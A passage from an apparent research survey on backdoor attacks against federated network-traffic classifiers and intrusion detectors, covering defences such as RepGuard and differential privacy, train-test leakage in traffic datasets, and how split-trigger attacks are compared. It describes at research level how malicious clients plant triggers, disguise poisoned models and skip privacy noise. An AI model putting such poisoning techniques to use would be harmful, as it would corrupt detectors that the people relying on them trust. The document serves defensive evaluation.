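In the moderate setting, RepGuard reduced the attack success rate to 49%. Tusar and Sazid then let the server add the attacker's exact trigger to its root flows and lower the score of any client whose model labelled the triggered flows benign. The attack success rate fell to 12%, while macro-F1 barely changed. The defence therefore looks about four times as effective when the server has the trigger, which a real defender would lack.

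They also attribute earlier near-zero attack success rates against this type of defence to knowledge of the trigger. That explanation is too broad, because FLTrust's original 3% did not depend on such knowledge. But the result is a good reason to distrust a backdoor filter tested only on triggers known in advance.

The components that do not need the trigger helped less. Without root anchoring, the attack's success rate rose from 49% to 71%. Adding a memory of each client's past scores lowered it to 39%, and the Weibull step lowered it to 37%, but both figures varied widely between seeds.

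Tusar and Sazid also tested an attacker who knew how RepGuard worked. While planting the backdoor, this attacker disguised the model by keeping its hidden-layer values on clean flows close to those of the global model. The disguise made no measurable difference to the attack's success rate, which was 39%, compared with 40% for the standard attack. The researchers suggest that looking normal conflicts with learning the backdoor. However, a strong conflict should have reduced the success rate as they gave the disguise more weight, and the rate stayed between 39% and 44% as that weight increased up to 40-fold. The standard attack may already have looked normal on clean flows, leaving little to disguise. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks exist.

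### Privacy noise as a defence

Researchers had good reason to hope that differential privacy would stop backdoors. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) explains that poisoning works when a few training examples have a large effect on the model, and differential privacy limits that effect. For any set of possible models, it guarantees

P(with the flow) ≤ e^ε × P(without the flow) + δ,

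where each P is the probability that training produces a model in that set, and δ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε means more noise and better privacy. At ε = 0.32, one flow can make an outcome at most about 1.4 times as likely, ignoring δ. At ε = 16.5, the limit is about 15 million times, which is almost no protection.

Early experiments with adding noise as a defence were encouraging. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) tested a backdoor in a model that recognises handwritten digits. The backdoor's success rate fell from 88% to 10% when the clients added noise, and to 6% when the server did.

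Tusar and Sazid found much less benefit on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

| ε | Macro-F1 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5 | 0.654 | 90% |
| 2.14 | 0.637 | 77% |
| 0.73 | 0.653 | 78% |
| 0.32 | 0.623 | 73% |

The attack still succeeded 73% of the time at the strongest privacy setting. The noise may have helped somewhat, since the success rate was 17 percentage points lower than at the weakest setting, but the table doesn't show how much results varied between seeds or include a result without noise.

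The number of attackers could explain much of the difference. In the digit experiment, one of the 24 clients in each round was malicious, compared with as many as two of ten here. In addition, the guarantee covers only one flow at a time and weakens quickly for groups. For 100 poisoned flows, ε = 0.32 becomes 32, and the limit rises to a factor of about 80 trillion. Noise added by the server can instead protect a client's whole contribution, which seems better suited to stopping a malicious client, but Tusar and Sazid did not test it.

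A malicious client that controls its own training can also leave out the noise. Naseri and colleagues found that a backdoor could become more successful when only the honest clients added noise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that privacy noise weakens a backdoor much less if the malicious clients skip it. The noise is a poor defence against backdoors, though clients may still want it for privacy, and it reduced macro-F1 only slightly in this experiment.

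### When a weak classifier distorts the result

On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, all the defences reduced the success rate of the size-5 trigger, from 99.9% with FedAvg to between 40% and 59%. The difference between FedAvg and FLTrust was statistically significant (p = 0.0007). RepGuard+ had the lowest success rate, but it was not significantly lower than FLTrust's.

The dataset makes this apparent success hard to interpret. About 96% of its flows are benign, and the rarest of its ten classes has five examples. Balanced accuracy is the average share of each class that a detector recognises, so a detector that called every flow benign would score 0.10. FedAvg's model scored 0.152, so it was probably missing most attacks with or without the trigger. FLTrust scored 0.234 and RepGuard+ 0.281, so some of the fall in attack success may come from better detection in general rather than from any effect on the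 backdoor.

On NF-ToN-IoT, by contrast, the attack succeeded only 33% of the time with undefended FedAvg and nearly always with the defences. Tusar and Sazid attribute the 33% to a weak classifier, not to resistance to the attack. A weak classifier can put triggered flows in the wrong attack class, and the attack succeeds only if they are labelled benign. By improving the classifier, the defences may also have made it better at learning the trigger.

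### A defence that could not be reproduced

Tusar and Sazid also tried to include P4P, a defence for federated intrusion detectors published earlier in 2026. P4P compares each model's responses to probe inputs with a trusted reference. It also filters updates by size, checks for anomalies and tracks how suspicious each client has been over time. Its code was not public, so they rebuilt it from the published description.

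Their version of P4P performed very badly, with a macro-F1 of 0.275 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, slightly below undefended FedAvg, and 0.074 on NF-ToN-IoT. The backdoor succeeded at least 99% of the time on both. P4P's designers had reported gains in accuracy, so Tusar and Sazid suspect that their own settings were wrong and that the filters excluded honest clients with unusual traffic. They sensibly do not claim that RepGuard is better than P4P. The attempt provides little evidence about how good P4P is, but it shows how hard it is to check a defence without its code.

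### Differences between seeds and experiments

Six seeds are clearly better than one, but the results still vary a lot. When the clients' data differed most, the backdoor succeeded 48% of the time with RepGuard, 86% with FLTrust and 100% with FedAvg. RepGuard's standard deviation across seeds was 31 points, so the 95% confidence interval for its average is roughly 15% to 81%. In an earlier run with three seeds, the average was 36%.

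For RepGuard's lead over FLTrust in this case, the paired t-test gives p = 0.008, but the Wilcoxon test, which uses only the order of the differences and their signs, gives p = 0.06. With six seeds, the Wilcoxon test cannot give a value below 0.03, and it reaches that only if all six favour the same method. The lead is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. It nearly disappeared when the clients had similar data, where the backdoor succeeded 94% of the time with RepGuard and 98% with FLTrust.

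Results also differ between experiments that seem to use the same setting. All rows below use CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and a trigger of size 1.

| Experiment | FedAvg | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying how much clients differ, at the usual level | 92% | 99% | 64% |
| Varying the number of attackers, with two | 94% | 98% | 68% |
| Varying the number of attackers, with one | 84% | 67% | 49% |
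| Comparing types of attacker, standard attack | 84% | 58% | 40% |
| Testing RepGuard's components | not tested | not tested | 49% |

The paper says only that up to two clients are malicious. The last two experiments may have used one, since their figures are closer to those in the row with one attacker. If so, the fall from 49% to 12% with knowledge of the trigger applies to a single attacker, and the benefit against two remains unmeasured.

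## Audits of datasets and experimental designs

Tusar and Sazid removed errors from how researchers test defences, but still had to rely on public traffic datasets. If a classifier can find the right labels in a dataset without learning how applications behave, researchers can learn little about real classifiers from even a careful backdoor experiment on it. Other researchers have audited these datasets, and some have audited how experiments compare attacks.

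### One flow in both training and test data

Some classifiers label single packets instead of whole flows. Researchers often test them by shuffling all the packets and using 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Packets from one flow then end up in both the training and the test data. For a test packet from a ten-packet flow, the chance that none of the other nine packets is in the training data is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million.

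If packets from the same flow are in both the training and test sets, a model can label the test packets using numbers in the TCP header that identify the flow. Each side of a connection picks a random starting sequence number, out of about 4.3 billion, and raises it by the number of bytes it sends. Suppose a client starts at 2,913,000,000 and sends 12,000 bytes. If a training packet has the number 2,913,004,000 and the label "website A", a model can give the same label to a test packet numbered 2,913,005,400 without using anything else in it. A random number would fall within 100,000 of the training packet's number only about once in 21,000 times. Acknowledgement numbers, which count the other side's bytes, and TCP timestamps can identify the flow in the same way. On a live network, new flows have new random numbers, so the numbers learned in training don't help the model classify them.

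*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) measured how much classifiers depend on such clues. It tested models that first train on unlabelled traffic, as language models do on text, and then learn a labelled task, in this case recognising which of 120 websites a packet came from. The table gives the results for ET-BERT, one of the best-known of these models.

| Test of ET-BERT | Accuracy |
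|---|---|
| Packets split at random | 97.4% |
| Same split, with sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps randomised in the test packets | 19.5% |
| Same split, with these fields randomised in training and test packets | 52.2% |
| All packets of a flow kept on the same side of the split | 28.0% |

The clearest evidence of a shortcut is that accuracy fell by 78 points, to 19.5%, when only three kinds of header field in the test packets changed. ET-BERT reached 52.2% when it trained without those fields. That is still well above the 28.0% for separated flows, so packets from one flow probably share other clues too.

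Four other models scored between 71% and 98% with the random split and between 37% and 44% with separated flows. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers also cut every training class to the size of the smallest when they separated the flows. In a related test, ET-BERT improved when they left the classes unbalanced.

Encrypted traffic could still be classified when the models received whole flows instead of single packets. With the flows still separate, the best model identified the correct website 90.8% of the time.

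### Fields that give the answer away

Separating flows does not help if the same server's address appears in both the training and test sets. In 348 experiments, Wickramasinghe and colleagues retrained ET-BERT and a similar model, YaTC, with selected fields hidden. Hiding device addresses, IP addresses and port numbers reduced average accuracy from 96% to 51% for ET-BERT and from 90% to 62% for YaTC. With the data preparation that each model's designers had published, randomising all the suspect fields reduced accuracy by 32 percentage points for ET-BERT and 25 for YaTC.

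The same experiments bear on the dispute over whether ciphers leave patterns that a model can learn. Given only the encrypted payload and ten classes to choose from, ET-BERT scored 9% to 14%, about the same as guessing. YaTC scored 22% to 38%, and replacing the encrypted bytes with random ones barely changed this. When the researchers overwrote every encrypted byte with the same value, so that only the payload's length remained, YaTC improved to between 33% and 50%. It had apparently learned from the length, and the encrypted bytes made that harder.

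Much of the traffic in older datasets may not be encrypted. Wickramasinghe and colleagues classed 98.9% of the sessions in ISCXVPN2016 as unencrypted, along with 94.7% in USTC-TFC2016, a malware dataset, and 89.3% in ISCXTor2016, a Tor dataset. These figures may be too high, because the researchers looked only for TLS, its UDP variant and QUIC, so sessions with other kinds of encryption could count as unencrypted. They also counted sessions instead of bytes, so a brief lookup counts as much as a long video. Even so, ISCXVPN2016 is a poor stand-in for modern encrypted traffic, and FLIC, FedETC, TrojanFlow and SHeRAA-FL all used it.

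### Repeated flows

Flows can also repeat one another. In *When Simple Model Just Works*, Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025) examined 12 datasets and found that over 50% of the samples were redundant in more than half of them. They compared flows by packet size and direction, and many flows still matched when they included timing. Some of this repetition is natural, since programs follow fixed protocols and different people's phones send the same requests to the same service.

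A very simple classifier can exploit the repetition. The researchers used nearest neighbour, which gives each test flow the label of the most similar training flow. It reached 99.84% accuracy on CICIDS2017, 0.09 percentage points below the best published result they found. A score of 99.9% on this dataset is therefore very weak evidence of a new neural network's quality.

Jerabek and colleagues accept that repeats between training and test data are harmless if they would also occur in real use, but random splitting creates more repeats than a deployed classifier would encounter. On one of their datasets, which is for detecting DNS lookups hidden inside HTTPS, accuracy was 98.66% with a random split but 79.61% when the test traffic went to DNS servers absent from training. On CESNET-QUIC22, accuracy was 79.4% with a random split and 71.0% on traffic recorded three weeks after the training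 data.

In CICIDS2017, 52.4% of samples labeled as attacks are identical to at least one sample labeled benign. A detector that flagged all of these attacks would also flag at least 9.12% of benign flows. The highest possible accuracy is still 99.97%, so one label must be far more common than the other in most groups of identical flows.

### Errors in the CIC intrusion datasets

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made CICIDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 by staging attacks on test networks. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found faults in how the institute generated the CICIDS2017 traffic, grouped packets into flows, calculated features and assigned labels. They rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the audit to CSE-CIC-IDS2018. *Errors in the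 CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* shows that such mistakes affect the detection results that researchers report.

Some dataset errors change what a class represents. According to *NetSentry* (2022), two attack classes in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, password guessing against FTP servers and a slow denial-of-service attack, contain only SYN and RST packets. A SYN packet requests a TCP connection and an RST packet refuses or aborts it, so these flows contain no password guesses, and a detector that recognises them has learned to detect failed connections.

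Researchers have published corrected versions of both datasets, as *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) describes, but Jerabek and colleagues report that most people still use the original CICIDS2017. Similar problems may remain in datasets that nobody has checked as closely. Flood, Engelen and colleagues examined seven popular intrusion datasets by hand in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (2024). They point out that such audits are rare because network data is difficult to inspect.

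### What shortcuts do to a backdoor result

A backdoor can look stronger than it is when packets from the same flow appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 50 packets of a 100-packet Skype flow and labels them email. The other 50 packets go into the test set. The tester adds the same trigger to them, and the model labels them all email. The model may have learned the trigger, or only that this range of sequence numbers belongs to email. Testing the triggered packets on an unpoisoned model would not distinguish these explanations, because that model never saw the false labels. The tester would have to run the same packets through the poisoned model without the trigger, or use flows that contributed no packets to training.

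The test can also understate how well the trigger would work on new traffic. If the attacker poisoned other flows and this one kept its correct labels in training, its sequence numbers indicate Skype while the trigger indicates email, and the model may follow the sequence numbers.

Main-task accuracy is also unreliable when packets from the same flow appear in both the training and test sets. A poisoned model could become worse at recognising new flows and still score 97% on test packets from flows it saw in training. With such a split, unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that an attack is stealthy.

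The backdoor experiments in earlier sections differ in how exposed they are to leakage between training and test data. SHeRAA-FL splits its data by packet and keeps the sequence numbers, so leakage may have inflated its accuracy. Leakage could not have inflated its attack success rate, because the trigger appears to overwrite the whole packet, including the sequence number. TrojanFlow's inputs contain no sequence numbers, but its overlapping samples cause a similar problem. GABAttack treats each flow as one item, which avoids packet-level leakage, though repeated flows could still produce identical triggered examples in the training and test data.

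Most of the RepGuard intrusion detection results use CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which has two faulty classes. Unless the researchers removed these classes, some of the "attacks" that a trigger caused the model to label benign were only failed connections, which also occur in ordinary traffic. The model may label such flows benign even if the backdoor has little effect.

The best remedy is to test on traffic from a different setting. Zhao and Boffa built ShortcutCatcher, a procedure that looks for the features a model relies on, tests the model in other scenarios, and removes features that would not be valid in use. It made classifiers generalise up to three times better to new scenarios.

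### More attackers or a better trigger

Comparisons between attacks can mislead even when the data are sound. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. The original experiments compared four malicious clients that had one piece each with a single client that had the whole trigger. The four clients did better, and later researchers attributed this to splitting the trigger, even though there were also four times as many attackers.

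In November 2026, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, separated the two effects. They reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the complete one. They then ran that comparison on images, with three main arrangements:

- one malicious client with the complete trigger
- four malicious clients, each with the complete trigger
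- four malicious clients, each with a different quarter of the trigger

Most runs used 100 clients. In each round, the server sampled ten of them and averaged their models with equal weights. Within each comparison, the arrangements used the same clients, data and sampling order, so differences in their results are unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling. The reported total of 875 paired runs seems to include 20 that did not finish.

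Adding attackers raised the attack success rate with every random seed, and the average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points across settings. The largest gain came with 14 attackers; with four, the gain was at most 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the split and unsplit versions were tuned equally.

The researchers also reproduced DBA's apparent advantage. In a test where attackers enlarged their updates, as in model replacement, the attack success rate after 100 honest rounds was 8.5 points higher with four attackers who each used a piece of the trigger than with one attacker who used the whole trigger. With four attackers who each used the whole trigger, it was 22.8 points higher. A single attacker who took part four times came within 6.1 points of those four. The advantage therefore came from submitting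 four malicious updates, whether one attacker or four sent them.

In some early runs, the split trigger looked up to 56.1 points worse than the complete one. The researchers had chosen the malicious clients' number of training epochs to suit the complete trigger, and two epochs were often too few to plant a split one. When they allowed up to six epochs for both, the split trigger did slightly better in those tests.

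### Pieces that work alone

Splitting the trigger does have some effect of its own. The trigger in these experiments consists of four short bars. When the bars were close together in one corner of a CIFAR-10 image, as in the original attack, the split version was 9.6 points less successful than the complete one after 100 honest rounds. With one bar in each corner, the split version was 16.6 points more successful.

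Models trained on pieces also learned several triggers. In these models, the best single piece was typically 86% as successful as the complete trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. A defence could therefore, in principle, disable the complete trigger but leave a piece that still works. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that used DBA as a test, and none had tested for this. They did not see it happen in their own tests, where Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust also filtered split triggers about as well as complete ones, or better.

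The finding about extra attackers is very consistent, but the findings about layout are more tentative. Each setting was run with only five seeds, and the researchers added the layout tests after seeing the main results. Moving the bars to the corners also changed both the distance between them and their position in the image, so it is unclear which mattered.

### What BackFed standardised

Differences in experimental design also make other attacks hard to compare. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) put 14 attacks and 17 defences into one software framework for images and text. They found that earlier studies differed in how often attackers take part, how much clients' data differ, and whether FedAvg weights clients by the size of their data. Studies also differed in whether all malicious clients had the same dataset, which greatly affected how strong and lasting some attacks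 were.

Dao and colleagues also found errors in the code. Image software usually rescales pixel values before they reach the model, and most attacks added the trigger after this step. A trigger added there can have values that no picture would produce, much as a feature-space trigger can have values that no real traffic would produce. One attack, A3FL, allowed values from −2 to 2 where real inputs ranged from 0 to 1, and it became significantly weaker when they corrected this. The published tests of another attack, Neurotoxin, used the same data to train the backdoor and to evaluate it.

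The standard test in *BackFed*, by Dao and colleagues, is stricter than most traffic experiments. The attacker controls 10% of the clients, and the server samples them at random like any others. The attack runs for 300 rounds on a model that has already converged, and honest clients then train for another 300 rounds. GABAttack's published follow-up covers two rounds. Lian and colleagues report that split triggers were weaker than complete ones in *BackFed* when both had the same share of attackers. According to them, *BackFed* attributes this to random sampling, which rarely brings all the pieces of a split trigger into the same round.

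### Which lessons carry over to traffic

The lesson about the number of attackers should carry over, because the server averages parameters the same way regardless of what the model classifies. It applies to GABAttack, where the number of malicious clients is unclear, so nobody can tell how much the genetic search for a trigger contributed. A fair test would compare GABAttack's trigger with a simple fixed trigger used by the same clients.

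BackFed's lesson about the input pipeline also applies to network traffic. An experimenter should add a traffic trigger to the packets before calculating the features, as PCAP-Backdoor does. Adding the trigger to features that are already scaled repeats the error in the image code.

None of these studies tests a traffic trigger split across clients, where one client might train on flows with a padded first packet and another on flows with an unusual delay. The result about image corners gives little guidance, because a list of flow statistics has no corners and neighbouring positions in it need not be related. Packet sequences are ordered, so distance within them could matter. Pieces of a traffic trigger may also interfere with one another, since padding and extra packets both change the average packet length. If single pieces worked alone, a trigger might still work when the network loses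 or delays some of its packets, making it more practical than current tests suggest.

Traffic defences also need tests against attackers who adapt to them. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke 13 defences using at most four malicious clients out of 20, with full knowledge of each defence and of the honest clients' updates.

### Traffic compared with images and text

Traffic has some advantages over images and text as a setting for backdoor research, but public traffic data rarely preserve them.

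| | Images | Text | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the trigger | easy in a file, harder in front of a camera | easy, by typing it | possible for a sender, within the limits of the protocol |
| Natural clients | writers in FEMNIST, none in CIFAR-10 | individual users | homes and organisations, seldom marked in public data |
| Class balance | equal in CIFAR-10 | a few words are very common | benign flows far outnumber most attacks |
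| Shared federated backdoor tests | BackFed | BackFed | not covered by BackFed |

**Trigger realism.** Realistic triggers are easiest to create in text, where anyone can type a chosen phrase. Traffic attackers also send the input themselves, but they have to keep the connection working and its features consistent with each other. Researchers can check feature consistency even without the original packets. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of evasion on corrected CICIDS2017 data, measures how often changes to features break the arithmetic relationships between them, and repeats the attack with those relationships enforced. The same check would suit the size-2 and size-5 triggers in the RepGuard tests.

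**Client boundaries.** Text datasets have much clearer client boundaries than traffic datasets. BackFed includes posts by 83,293 Reddit users and a sentiment dataset with messages by 660,120 users, and each user is a client. Its FEMNIST images contain handwriting from 3,550 people. Homes and organisations are equally natural clients for traffic, but public traffic datasets usually hide or lack the information needed to separate them. CICIDS2017 is an extreme case because a program generated its benign traffic by imitating 25 employees. The Sentinel-Flow study divided this dataset among up to 40 clients, which is more than the number of simulated employees.

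**Class imbalance.** CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so a model that fails on one class loses about ten points of accuracy. The corrected CICIDS2017 data in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* contain 1,432,904 benign flows and 7,695 port scans after cleaning, so failing on port scans would barely change overall accuracy. Traffic is therefore a more demanding test of whether researchers can notice a backdoor's side effects, provided they report results for each class.

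Traffic researchers share datasets but prepare and split them differently, so two scores on ISCXVPN2016 may come from different tasks. Some tasks are also too easy. On CICIDS2017 and two other intrusion datasets, Jerabek and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method came within 0.15 points of the highest possible accuracy, but it fell about 27 points short on CESNET-QUIC22, where the training and test data came from different weeks of real traffic. CESNET-QUIC22 would be a much better basis for a shared test of application classifiers, although it has no labelled attacks for testing intrusion detectors.
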